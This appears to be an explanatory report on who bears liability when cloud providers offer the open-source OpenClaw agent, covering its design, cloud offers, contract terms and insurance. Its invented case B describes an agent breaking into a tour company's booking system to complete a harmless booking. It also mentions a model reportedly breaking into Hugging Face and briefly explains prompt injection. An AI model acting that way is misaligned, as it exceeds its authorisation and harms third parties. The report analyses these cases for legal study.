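# Who is responsible for harm when cloud platforms distribute open-source AI agents

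## How cloud companies distribute open-source agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks by operating other programs, accounts and files. OpenClaw, a free agent that spread very quickly in early 2026, can answer email, make reservations, edit files and run commands on the machine that hosts it. Its code is open source, so anyone may copy it, change it and sell services built on it. From late January 2026, cloud companies in the United States and China offered OpenClaw as a one-click deployment. This lets a customer start a preconfigured agent on a rented server without installing it by hand.

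When such an agent leaks private data or damages a computer system, someone has to bear the loss. The developers write and publish the agent's code. A model provider supplies the language model that the agent calls to decide what to do. The cloud provider rents out the server and offers the agent on it, and the user starts the agent, connects accounts to it and gives it tasks. How much each of these parties controls varies a good deal between cloud offers. The person harmed may be the user or a third party who has no contract with the developers, the cloud provider or the user.

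### How OpenClaw works

*'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes OpenClaw as a harness: instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has done so far. OpenClaw does not contain a language model, so the user picks one from an AI company to make the decisions.

Suppose a user sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment. The message arrives at the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that runs continuously, receives messages and passes commands to the agent. OpenClaw sends the request to the model, along with its stored memory and any relevant skill. A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, in the form of a folder containing a text file of instructions for a particular task. The model returns a first step, such as reading the calendar. OpenClaw carries out that step, sends the result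 back to the model and gets the next step. This repeats until the model returns an answer, which the gateway delivers to the user's phone.

OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single gateway that holds all the messaging accounts on a machine. Phones and laptops can also connect to it, and the agent can then use their cameras, screen recordings and location. By default the gateway listens only at the machine's internal address, which can't be reached directly from the internet. A new device connecting from elsewhere needs the user's approval, and the developers recommend a private network or an encrypted tunnel for remote access. These defaults make sense on a laptop, but the user of a rented server always connects remotely, so whoever prepares the server has to decide how to let the user in and keep everyone else out.

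The agent needs broad permissions to be of much use. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, it can run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), read and write files, use network services, and message anyone if it has access to a messaging account. In the standard set-up for a single user, it runs commands without asking first, which the developers say is intentional. They also advise users to assume that somebody will manipulate the model, and to limit in advance what a manipulated agent could do. One method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. The developers do not count a prompt injection as a vulnerability in OpenClaw unless it also gets past an access control or a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

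Anyone who can message an agent can use its powers. A team whose members trust each other can accept this, but the developers do not support strangers sharing a gateway. They tell companies that host several customers to run a separate gateway for each.

### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, raised a trademark complaint, and Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. On 14 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a new non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project.

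By that time OpenClaw had more stars than any other software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Next Web (2026) reported 335,000 stars in late March, with 2 million active users and more than 13,700 skills on ClawHub, the project's public skill store. A star is only a bookmark, so the user figure is the better guide to scale, though it counts people who rent a server together with people who run the agent at home. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026 with faster installation, a redesigned interface and sessions that several people can share, but users still had to switch on the sandbox themselves.

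Since the handover, anyone with a complaint against the developers faces a non-profit that gives its software away. Cloud companies have meanwhile begun sponsoring the project. Tencent and its cloud unit appeared on OpenClaw's list of sponsors on 16 March, days after Steinberger publicly accused Tencent of copying the project's data, according to Caixin's *Tencent Joins OpenClaw Sponsors After Data-Scraping Spat With Founder* (2026). ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, announced its sponsorship on 2 April, and Caixin's *ByteDance's Volcengine Powers AI Growth With OpenClaw Partnership* (2026) lists OpenAI and Baidu among the other sponsors. Volcano Engine also plans to help build a Chinese mirror of ClawHub, so it would be distributing strangers' skills as well as renting out the servers that run them.

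### The cloud offers and their scale

DigitalOcean, an American company that rents servers mainly to programmers and small businesses, was early to offer the agent. Its catalogue page, *Moltbot* (2026), dates from 29 January, during the three days when the software had that name. The company offered an image, a ready-made copy of an operating system with software installed and configured, from which a cloud server starts. At first the image needed a server costing at least $24 a month. DigitalOcean explained that it had released the tool immediately instead of waiting to make the image smaller. By 11 February it had cut the entry price to $12 a month.

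Tencent Cloud put OpenClaw on Lighthouse, its line of small servers. Its guide, *Mastering OpenClaw*, refers to a template numbered 2026.1.29, which suggests that Tencent Cloud started at about the same time as DigitalOcean. Baidu added one-click access to OpenClaw to its main app on 14 February. On 4 March, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in *Amazon Lightsail now offers OpenClaw, a private self-hosted AI assistant* (2026) that the agent was available in 15 regions on Lightsail, its simplified server product.

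Over the next few days, cloud companies released versions that customers could use without dealing with a server themselves. Volcano Engine launched ArkClaw on 9 March. It opens in a web page and is free to subscribers to one of the company's paid programming plans, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance joins OpenClaw race with launch of cloud-based ArkClaw* (2026). Baidu's DuClaw followed two days later. The first month of DuClaw and Baidu's own programming plan together cost 17.8 yuan ($2.59) instead of the usual 142 yuan, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases DuClaw as its 'OpenClaw', joining fierce Chinese AI race* (2026).

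Alibaba Cloud charges from $8 a month for its smallest server to $48 for one with enough memory for long, complicated jobs, and it advertised the smallest at a promotional $0.99. In March, Huawei Cloud published a deployment template that takes about ten minutes to run (Huawei Cloud, *Deploying OpenClaw Agents*, 2026). In April, it added a ready-made image as an open beta (Huawei Cloud, *What's New*).

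In China, cloud companies recruited users in person. Nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on a Friday in March so that engineers from its cloud unit could install OpenClaw on their laptops, Gordon reports. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) describes free installation and tutorials as a way to win cloud customers, and Caixin's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026) gives the same motive for the race to make set-up easier.

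Lu reports in *Tencent unveils five OpenClaw agents in race to control AI interfaces* that Tencent said more than 100,000 people were using OpenClaw on Lighthouse. Lu adds that Tencent expects recurring revenue from agents' use of computing power and models. AWS also charges for use. The software is free, but customers pay AWS for the server, every message the model processes, backups, and data traffic above an allowance, according to AWS's *Get started with OpenClaw on Lightsail*.

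The enthusiasm then cooled. Chinese authorities warned of security risks in March, and by early April Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) was describing users who had found the agent too difficult, slow and expensive to set up. Such problems make the offers that require the least from customers more attractive, and in those offers the cloud provider makes most of the decisions.

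### Four kinds of offer

"Offering OpenClaw" covers four rather different things.

A cloud provider may rent out a bare server, on which the user installs OpenClaw. AWS recommends this option to technical teams that want full control. AWS's *Security in Amazon Lightsail* assigns responsibility for the infrastructure to AWS and responsibility for the security of what runs on it to the customer. This division is clear with a bare server. The provider may not know that the customer is running an agent.

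For most of the offers described so far, the provider built the image itself and made important choices about its setup and security. AWS selected a default model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6), put the agent's tools in a sandbox and set the gateway's access token, which works like a password, to change every day. DigitalOcean runs the agent in an isolated container behind a firewall. Tencent Cloud blocks access to the control panel from the server's public address unless the user enables it. Alibaba Cloud gives each server a random port and token and installs a tool that scans skills before they run.

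The user can undo much of this. AWS concedes that inside its sandbox the agent works mainly as a basic chatbot, and it publishes the commands that let tools run directly on the server without asking permission. Those commands roughly restore the default that OpenClaw's developers chose. A user who follows the provider's instructions to make the product useful therefore removes one of the provider's main protections.

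Updates are a weaker point of these images because users have to carry them out themselves. On Lightsail, the user has to log in to the server and type a command, because the "Update" button in OpenClaw's control panel does not work there. DigitalOcean provides an update script that the user has to run. Tencent Cloud tells customers who want the newest template to reinstall the server, which erases what is on it. A server also keeps many of the settings it was created with. Lightsail servers created with OpenClaw 2026.2.17 change their token only when the user does so by hand, while those created with version 2026.3.2 or later change it daily.

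A new server may also start with an older version of the software. In June, *huawei-cloud-flexus-l-server-openclaw-deployment*, a ClawHub add-on for deploying to Huawei Cloud, still listed version 2026.1.30, from January, as the default image. DigitalOcean's catalogue entry, *OpenClaw*, gives version 2026.7.1-2 in its heading but 2026.5.6 in its list of included software, so a customer cannot tell from the entry which one will start.

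Third parties sell other images in the cloud provider's marketplace, and their quality varies. NetBridgeData, which sells *OpenClaw* in Alibaba Cloud Marketplace, has customers open the gateway's port to the internet and reach the control panel over an unencrypted connection. The token is the server's hostname, which was never meant to be secret. NetBridgeData disclaims all liability in the listing. A seller in AWS Marketplace instead includes a firewall that blocks incoming connections unless a rule allows them. The Chinese firm Anchnet sells *Anchnet OpenClaw* in AWS Marketplace under its own licence terms, for 0.493 to 1.356 yuan an hour depending on the server. The marketplace does not vouch for sellers' descriptions.

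ArkClaw and DuClaw belong to the last kind, the managed or rebranded agent. Baidu handles the installation, so its customers do not select an image, set up a server or enter the keys that connect a model. They still choose among several models, give the agent its tasks and decide which accounts to connect.

| Kind of offer | Who chooses the version | Who chooses the default settings | Who installs updates |
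|---|---|---|---|
| Bare server | User | Developers, until the user changes them | User |
| Image built by the cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider; the user can change them | Usually the user, by command, script or reinstallation |
| Third party's image in the provider's marketplace | Seller | Seller; the user can change them | Usually the user; the seller may publish a newer image |
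| Managed or rebranded agent | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, within which the user picks models and accounts | Cloud provider |

Product names don't reliably reflect these differences. Alibaba Cloud calls its offer a "Managed Solution", but it is a server with a preconfigured image, and the company leaves users to review the logs, restrict the agent's permissions and keep skills up to date.

### The legal terms

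Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person or company would have done in the same position, and so caused the loss. For a cloud provider, the dispute would be over what a competent company checks before publishing a software image.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. A common example is blasting with explosives. If the blast cracks a neighbour's wall, the contractor is liable even if they were careful, but the neighbour must prove that the blast caused the crack. Under product liability, those who make or supply a defective product are liable to the people it injures, including people who never bought it. This liability is often strict, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective. Legal systems differ on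 whether software is a product and which losses can be compensated.

Secondary liability is liability for helping or enabling another person's wrong. It commonly depends on what the helper knew, and it requires that someone else committed a wrong. That requirement is hard to apply to agents, which may do something harmful that no human intended.

The hosting exemption frees a company from liability for what customers store with it, usually until it knows the material is illegal. Legislators wrote the exemption with web pages and uploaded files in mind. An agent looks fairly similar to those when a user installed it on a bare server, but much less so when the cloud provider selected, configured and advertised it.

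A contract can also shift losses between the cloud provider and the user, within legal limits, but it generally cannot take away the claims of a third party who never agreed to it.

### Two test cases

This report tests these rules on two invented cases under Chinese, European Union and United States law. It states sums of money without a currency so that the same facts can be used in all three places.

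In case A, a consumer with no technical training rents a server and starts OpenClaw from the cloud provider's image. The provider has left the gateway open to the internet with no effective protection, although the developers' default would have kept it closed. The consumer changes no settings and uploads family photographs and tax records for the agent to sort. An intruder finds the gateway and deletes the files, and restoring them costs 8,000. The consumer is the provider's customer and has accepted its terms. The intruder is the most obviously guilty but probably impossible to find.

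In case B, the image is sound and there is no intruder. A user makes a lawful request for the agent to book places on a boat trip run by a small tour company. The booking page shows no free places, so the agent looks for another way. It finds a weakness in the booking system, breaks in and corrupts the database. The system is down for two weeks of the high season, and the company loses 100,000 in business.

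The tour company has no contract with the user, the cloud provider or the developers. It lost income, which many legal systems compensate less readily than injury or property damage. The user did not ask for a break-in, and the cloud provider had configured the server carefully. OpenClaw's code ran as its developers designed it, executing the steps that the model provider's model produced.

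## The case that the user is responsible

The user decides whether to run an agent, which accounts to connect to it and what to ask it to do. The user also gets the benefit, such as a tidy inbox. People are generally responsible for the damage they do with cars and other powerful tools, and the case for holding the user responsible applies the same reasoning to agents.

The user also knows things the cloud provider doesn't, such as what the agent is for and which accounts it can reach. AWS promises in its customer agreement not to access what customers keep on its servers unless it must do so to run the service or comply with the law. A provider that keeps this promise will rarely see a reckless instruction in time to stop it.

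This argument is strongest when the user has made the agent more dangerous. A user who follows AWS's published commands to let the agent's tools run outside the sandbox has reversed a safety decision AWS made for them. The argument is much weaker in case A, where the consumer changed no settings and the provider had left the gateway open. In case B, the user chose to run an agent, but the request was harmless.

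### Liability without fault

In case B, the tour company would struggle to win a negligence claim against the user, because asking an agent to book a boat trip is not obviously careless. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, proposes a rule that would remove this obstacle. Whoever deploys an AI would be liable for its actions as if they had carried them out themselves. The author argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm pays for it regardless of fault, because that party then has a reason to reduce the harm, whereas a fault-based rule rewards procedures that merely make a company look blameless.

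In the author's examples, whoever runs the AI is responsible for it, whether or not they own the hardware. A private individual who rents cloud servers to run DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, is responsible for what it does. If Google runs Kimi, another downloadable Chinese model, on its own hardware, Google is responsible. Anthropic remains responsible for Claude when it runs Claude on Google's hardware.

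Applied to OpenClaw, this rule makes the user liable for an agent on a bare server. It shifts the burden to the cloud provider when the provider runs the agent itself, as Baidu does with DuClaw. An image built by the provider is harder to classify, because the provider sets the agent up but the user starts it.

The case against the user is also harder to make because most OpenClaw users run the agent's software but not the model. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author says that if a user asks Claude for something innocuous and Claude commits a crime along the way, Anthropic should answer for having trained and safeguarded it badly. Case B fits that description, so by that reasoning the model provider would be responsible for the 100,000. To hold the user responsible instead, one has to argue that running an agent means giving a model the power to act. That is a reasonable argument, since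 the model's output is only text until OpenClaw executes it, but the essay doesn't make it.

Readers of the essay disagreed about the right comparison. One pointed out that farmers already pay for the damage their animals do, even when they weren't careless, but that the law doesn't treat a farmer as a criminal when a cow wanders off. The essay, by contrast, calls for criminal as well as civil liability. Another reader preferred the comparison with a parked delivery truck that rolls down a hill. The delivery company isn't automatically liable, and a court asks whether the driver forgot the brake or the company neglected maintenance. This reader thought a negligence rule works better when either of two parties might have caused the damage, because the court looks for the one who was careless.

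A third reader defended the no-fault rule, arguing that negligence law can punish a company for testing its model, because any danger it finds becomes evidence against it. That is a good reason to hold AI companies strictly liable, but a weak reason to do the same to someone who rents one small server and tests nothing. The author also accepted that the law should be more lenient with individuals who deploy an AI themselves.

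### Tencent Cloud's agreement

Cloud contracts already put most of the risk on the user. One of the most explicit is Tencent Cloud's *Lighthouse OpenClaw Connector Plugin Service Agreement*, last updated on 25 March 2026. It covers a plugin that lets international customers link an OpenClaw agent on Lighthouse to a second agent they have built on Tencent Cloud's development platform. Tencent Cloud's general terms also apply.

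According to Section I, the second agent could already hold conversations and call cloud services, and the link now lets it operate browsers, applications and operating systems through OpenClaw. In clause 1.2, Tencent Cloud says that it does not control where this happens, which may be on the user's own device or on a third-party server "such as Lighthouse". But Lighthouse is Tencent Cloud's own product, which the company describes in the same section as a server "that we provide". Tencent Cloud also warns in clause 1.3 that some operations, including deleting files, may be irreversible.

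Section II begins with Tencent Cloud describing itself as a neutral technical platform that does not control or supervise the agent. The user accepts all the consequences of connecting it. Nine clauses then deal with particular risks:

- **2.1, operations.** The agent may change files, log in to accounts, submit forms, place orders and transfer data. The user bears the results, including lost data, interrupted business and harm to third parties' rights.
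- **2.2, misunderstandings.** The agent may misread an instruction or do something unexpected. The user must give clear and precise instructions, and Tencent Cloud accepts no responsibility if the agent departs from them.
- **2.3, security.** The user answers for vulnerabilities, malicious software and configuration errors wherever the agent works.
- **2.4, models.** A user who connects their own model must make sure that it is lawful and that they have permission to use it. Users must follow the model provider's terms whichever model they choose.
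- **2.5, other people's systems.** Tencent Cloud is not in breach if a website changes or fails and the task goes wrong.
- **2.6, credentials.** The user must protect the tokens and keys that give access to the agent.
- **2.7, personal data.** The user has the legal duties that come with deciding how to process the data.
- **2.8, interruptions.** Tencent Cloud does not guarantee that any task will finish.
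- **2.9, licences.** The user must comply with OpenClaw's licences and usage policies.

Clause 2.2 covers something close to case B, in which the user's request was clear and the agent still did something nobody wanted. Under the clause, a clear request does not reduce the user's responsibility. Clause 2.3 is hard to reconcile with one-click deployment. It describes the environment as one the user provides and configures, but on Lighthouse, Tencent Cloud prepared the template and chose the initial settings.

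Tencent Cloud's own duties in section III are narrow. It checks the token on each request, routes the request and returns the result. It also keeps logs that include the requests and responses, and after an accident these could be the best evidence of what the user asked for. Tencent Cloud may suspend the service without liability, for instance if it believes that a customer's use could harm its reputation.

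Section IV limits Tencent Cloud's total liability to $100 and excludes liability for lost data and lost profit, to the extent that the law allows. The user must also indemnify Tencent Cloud, which means covering its costs when someone else brings a claim against it. This duty includes claims arising from the agent's actions and has no upper limit. If the tour company in case B sued Tencent Cloud and won 100,000, Tencent Cloud could demand that sum from the user. If a fault in the plugin destroyed the user's own files, the user could recover at most $100 and would have to claim it in English before three arbitrators in Singapore.

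### Huawei Cloud's risk notice

Huawei Cloud asks customers to read and acknowledge a list of dangers before they deploy its image. In a dispute, it could use this notice, *OpenClaw Risk Notice and Security Suggestions* (updated on 16 April 2026), as evidence that the user knew the risks and went ahead. The notice does not cap liability or demand an indemnity.

Huawei Cloud's notice openly states that OpenClaw runs directly on the server with the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent can take over the whole server. OpenClaw stores the keys to models and chat accounts in plain text. Its memory folder can hold summaries of private conversations, details of the user's relationships and a psychological profile, and the criminals behind two families of data-stealing software have already added such folders to their target lists. Huawei Cloud also describes an early flaw in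 which OpenClaw trusted any connection that appeared to come from its own machine, so a badly configured relay could make it trust every visitor from the internet.

Huawei Cloud has reduced some of these dangers itself. It keeps the gateway's port closed by default, and it says the relay problem does not arise if customers follow its guide. Its other advice requires some expertise to follow. It tells customers to separate the server from other systems with virtual networks and access-control lists, change keys regularly, give the agent as few permissions as possible, and require manual confirmation before the agent deletes files, sends emails or transfers money. Huawei Cloud also recommends three of its own security products, and customers would have to buy at least two of them.

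Some of the notice has too little detail to help anyone. A row on supply-chain risks from OpenClaw's name changes has a heading but no content. For prompt injection, the notice repeats its two suggestions for malicious skills.

The danger described in the permissions warning also depends on how the cloud platform chose to install the agent. Huawei Cloud uses the developers' official scripts, which leave OpenClaw running directly on the server, while DigitalOcean puts the agent in an isolated container. A user who accepts the danger by acknowledging Huawei Cloud's warning probably doesn't know that a different image would have reduced it.

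### The general terms of AWS

AWS relies on terms it wrote for all its cloud services. Under the customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, customers are responsible for everything that happens under their account, whether or not they authorised it, except to the extent that AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. This wording covers an agent's actions whether the agent resembles an employee, a contractor or a tool.

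| Issue | AWS | Tencent Cloud's plugin agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party software | The customer uses it by choice, and AWS gives no warranty | Tencent Cloud disclaims control of OpenClaw, and the customer bears the consequences |
| Security settings | The customer must configure services properly and keep backups; AWS promises reasonable measures to help protect the customer's content | The customer answers for configuration errors and vulnerabilities |
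| Indemnity | The customer covers third-party claims about its use; AWS covers claims that its services infringe intellectual property | The customer covers third-party claims about the agent; Tencent Cloud offers nothing in return |
| Liability cap | What the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months | $100 |
| Suspension | At once on notice, for example if the customer's use endangers a third party | At any time, with advance notice where Tencent Cloud can manage it |

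AWS's cap protects both sides, but it doesn't apply to indemnities, so it is only slightly fairer than Tencent Cloud's. AWS indemnifies customers only against intellectual property claims, while customers indemnify AWS against almost any third-party claim about their use of the service. In case B, a user on AWS's terms would therefore have unlimited liability to AWS, much like a user on Tencent Cloud's terms.

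If the provider in case A used AWS's terms, the consumer would recover very little under the contract. Suppose the server costs 20 a month, the intruder deletes the files after six months, and restoring them costs 8,000. The provider's liability would be capped at the 120 the consumer had paid. AWS also excludes liability for the value of the customer's content, so even recovering the 120 is doubtful.

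The consumer's one promising argument would be that AWS promises to take reasonable measures to help customers secure their content, and arguably breaks that promise if it publishes an image with an open gateway. But the promise is subject to AWS's disclaimers, including one that denies any warranty that content will be secure.

AWS's agreement does not make clear how to classify a machine image that AWS built. It divides software, including machine images, into the customer's content, AWS's content and third-party content. The image could be third-party content because OpenClaw comes from outside developers, or AWS's content because AWS built the image and made it available. It is not the customer's content when the server starts, because the customer did not upload it. AWS's website terms also disclaim responsibility for content that third parties post on the site, but that disclaimer fits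 a stranger's upload much better than an image AWS assembled itself. The classification hardly matters for warranties, since AWS disclaims them for both its own and third-party content. It could matter more when AWS argues that the customer was responsible for the image.

AWS enforces its acceptable-use policy, the contract's list of prohibited uses, through its service terms. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or the policy, it can ask the customer to remove it and can act itself after two business days. It can act without warning if the content is illegal or threatens its services. The service terms also make customers responsible for the licences of any software they run and for using AI features lawfully. These provisions let AWS stop a harmful agent but do not oblige it to look for one. The tour company could not sue to enforce them, because the customer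 agreement gives no rights to outsiders except those the indemnities cover.

AWS softens its terms for some customers. In the European Union, the general indemnity does not cover losses to the extent that AWS caused them through gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and the cap does not apply to such conduct. Australian consumers and small businesses get a similar exception to the indemnity, with gross negligence defined as a wilful and significant disregard of an obvious and material risk. An open gateway might meet that definition if the provider knew about it, but an engineer's ordinary oversight would not, and the user would still bear that loss under the contract.

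AI companies write similar contracts. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) analysed 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that the companies consistently made users responsible for whether the output was correct and lawful. The documents treat an agent's actions as the user's own use of the tool, however much the agent decided for itself. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, put actions such as manipulating software at the user's own risk and cap Anthropic's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount paid. The sample is small and covers only coding tools, but an OpenClaw user may be subject to such terms from both the cloud provider and the model provider, in addition to the MIT licence on OpenClaw's code.

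### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies justify this allocation by what each side controls. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine among many customers. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which on a rented server covers the operating system, the firewall settings and any applications the customer installed. AWS is therefore at fault if a burglar gets into the data centre, but the customer is at fault for never updating the operating system.

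AWS takes on more of the security for services where it does more of the work. For its storage service S3, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer mainly has to classify the data and control who can see it.

This model is harder to apply to an image built by the provider, which looks like a rented server but comes with some of the work already done. AWS, not the customer, installed OpenClaw on Lightsail, and its launch announcement promoted the security controls as "pre-configured and ready to use". The user still has to install updates. By the model's logic, AWS should be responsible for the state of the image when the server starts, and the user for what they change or neglect afterwards. By that reasoning, the provider is responsible for the open gateway in case A.

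ShanShan Pa, writing for ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, extends the model to AI by comparing it to cars. The model provider is the manufacturer, the platform that offers the AI is the dealer or rental company, and the user is the driver. A driver who causes an accident by speeding is to blame for it. But Pa also assigns duties to the dealer, including secure configuration, monitoring, audit logs and terms that customers can understand. A cloud provider that adopts the comparison therefore still has duties after it has made the AI available.

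The comparison doesn't hold in case B, where the user chose the goal but the agent chose to pursue it through somebody else's booking system. In any case, the shared responsibility model divides security work between a provider and its customers, and courts don't have to use it to decide who compensates a third party for harm.

### Strangers, beginners and users who cannot pay

These contracts don't bind the tour company, so they give the cloud provider no defence if the company sues it. The indemnity matters only afterwards, when the provider tries to recover the money from the user. Even between the provider and the user, consumer law may void some of the disclaimers. AWS revised its indemnity and liability limits in September 2025 to mention the restrictions that applicable law imposes.

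These arguments don't rule out holding the user responsible. A defender of user liability can reply that the tour company doesn't need a contract with the person whose agent broke in to sue them. But the company still needs a rule that makes the user liable, and negligence law may not provide one.

The case that the user is responsible is harder to make for beginners. According to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Managed Openclaw on Lightsail amid Critical Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), AWS launched the managed version in response to complaints from people with no experience running servers, who had struggled to install and secure OpenClaw by hand. AWS tells individual users that they can have an assistant running in minutes with no manual set-up. TechInformed reports that AWS also advised users at launch never to expose the gateway to the open internet. Someone who chose the one-click version because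 they didn't understand servers may not know what a gateway is or how to check whether theirs is exposed.

The warnings often assume that users supervise the agent more closely than the product requires. One seller in AWS Marketplace tells customers that its OpenClaw image is not a "set-and-forget appliance" and that they should review the actions the agent proposes. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking, so there may be no proposal to review. Treude found that AI companies rarely tell users about their obligations in the product itself. Huawei Cloud does better by showing its notice before deployment, but users who acknowledge its warning about access-control lists may still not know how to write one.

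A user who can't secure a server can still decide not to connect a bank account to it. They can also test the agent on unimportant files and back up the rest. It seems fair to expect that much of a beginner, and in case A a backup would have saved most of the 8,000. But these precautions protect only the user's own property. They would not have prevented the break-in at the tour company, because the agent needed only a browser and an ordinary request.

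Many users also could not pay for serious harm. An individual running an agent on a cheap server may be unable to raise 100,000. Readers of the no-fault essay noted that people could also set up a limited company to run the agent and shield their own assets. The tour company would then have a good claim but be unable to collect the money. The threat of liability also does less to make people careful when they have little to lose.

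One reader of the essay worried that if cloud providers were liable for whatever ran on their hardware, they would have to watch their customers much more closely. The author replied that liability should fall on whoever deploys the AI, and that people who only rent out hardware should be exempt.

### Insurance

Another way to deal with users who cannot pay for the harm is to require insurance, as many countries do for drivers, who can also cause more damage than they can afford. This would work for agents only if insurers were willing to cover them.

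Insurers have not settled whether cyber policies cover losses caused by AI agents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing how their policies apply to agents. Most cyber policies pay out after a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes a server down, but an agent can cause a loss while using access its owner deliberately gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the specialist insurer Armilla AI, said cyber policies will cover some of these losses, but cases with no conventional attacker are harder.

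If the user in case A were a business with a cyber policy, the claim would be fairly straightforward, because an intruder deleted files. In case B, the tour company's own cyber policy might cover its two weeks of lost business, since someone else's agent broke into its system. Lost business is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim. If the insurer paid, it could try to recover the money from the user.

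The user's own insurance cover is less certain. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event, and some executives say parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for particular AI risks. But insurers are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply rather than adding exclusions. QBE says its cyber policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

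Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance specifically for AI risks. Claims Journal gives examples of these risks, including underperforming models, false or misleading output, and intellectual property infringement, but doesn't mention a break-in at a stranger's business. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices.

One of the insurance exclusions under discussion applies when a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once. If 10,000 customers start the same image from a cloud provider, with the same open gateway, an insurer that covers many of them faces all their claims together. A user could do everything expected of them, including buying insurance, and still lose their cover because of a mistake in an image they had no part in building.

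By October 2026, insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars from agents that escape control, according to Sina's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), summarising *Financial Times* reporting. They and their lawyers were studying who would pay if incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face led to lawsuits. Insurance executives expected that people might sue the heads of AI companies, which could trigger the policies that cover directors and officers against personal liability. Those policies would not cover a person who had rented a server to run OpenClaw.

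## The case that the developers are responsible

Before anyone rents a server, OpenClaw's developers decide how much the agent can do without asking. They leave the sandbox and the approval prompts off by default. A consumer who starts OpenClaw with one click has probably never heard of these choices, and the tour company in case B had no say in them.

The developers are also likely to hear about weaknesses before anyone else. They ask people who find a vulnerability in OpenClaw to report it by email and not to publish it until it has been fixed. On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger counted 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The developers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 critical reports, but the other 14 were critical flaws, reported in under four months, in a program that holds people's passwords.

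The developers can also repair the code. A cloud provider can fix only its own image, whereas a fix in OpenClaw's code protects every later copy. Servers that are already running don't get the fix until someone installs the update.

### What a safer design would cost

A lawyer for the tour company would probably argue that OpenClaw has a design defect, meaning that even a copy made exactly as designed is dangerous. In many courts, the injured party has to point to a reasonable alternative design, and the court weighs what that design would have cost against the harm it would have prevented.

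The developers have published one alternative themselves. An earlier version of OpenClaw's security guide contains a "hardened baseline" that takes about a minute to apply. It keeps the gateway off the network, requires a long random token, forbids the agent from running commands, and removes its automation and file-handling tools. The guide tells users to start with these settings and then turn tools back on selectively. A claimant could reasonably ask why these settings aren't the default.

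An agent with those settings can do little except exchange messages. It couldn't have sorted the photographs in case A, and it probably couldn't have used the booking page in case B. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainers recall that users complained when the restrictions on the agent's workspace were tightened, and Steinberger says it is hard to find a default that is both convenient and safe enough.

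Asking for approval before every command would be a smaller change, since the agent would keep all its tools and the setting already exists. But someone who sends a request from their phone might then have to approve a dozen steps. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on liability for agents, Yao (2026) accepts that users may get used to confirmation requests, which would then protect nobody.

Yao's own proposal is narrower. It would require an agent to describe what it plans to do and get the user's consent only before an act that is irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties. Coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI already ask before some operations, though they look for technical risks more than legal ones. OpenClaw's developers have built a similar option. By the end of April, users could run OpenClaw with OpenAI's Codex and have a feature called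 Guardian check each action.

Dangerous acts can be hard to recognise. A program can easily detect that the agent is about to delete a folder, but the break-in in case B might have looked like ordinary web requests until one of them worked. The tour company would have a plausible design-defect claim, but it would therefore need an expert to show that a check of this kind would have stopped the agent.

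The claim is much weaker in case A, because the developers' default kept the gateway closed and the cloud provider opened it. The project's security policy treats exposure to the public internet as outside its scope. OpenClaw also puts the word "dangerously" in the names of many of its riskiest settings, so an engineer who turns one on can hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger.

### The agent as a contractor

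Yao divides responsibility according to how the user and the agent were working together at the step that caused the harm, so the division can differ between cases involving the same product.

| How they worked together | Example | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The user controls every step | A text editor | The maker, if the tool is defective or lacks a proper warning |
| The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | An agent arranges a speaking slot | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
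| The agent gives advice and the user acts on it | A lawyer files a brief with invented cases | The developer if the product hid its uncertainty; the user if they ignored clear warnings |
| The agent departs from the user's goal | A companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm | The developer, without proof of carelessness |

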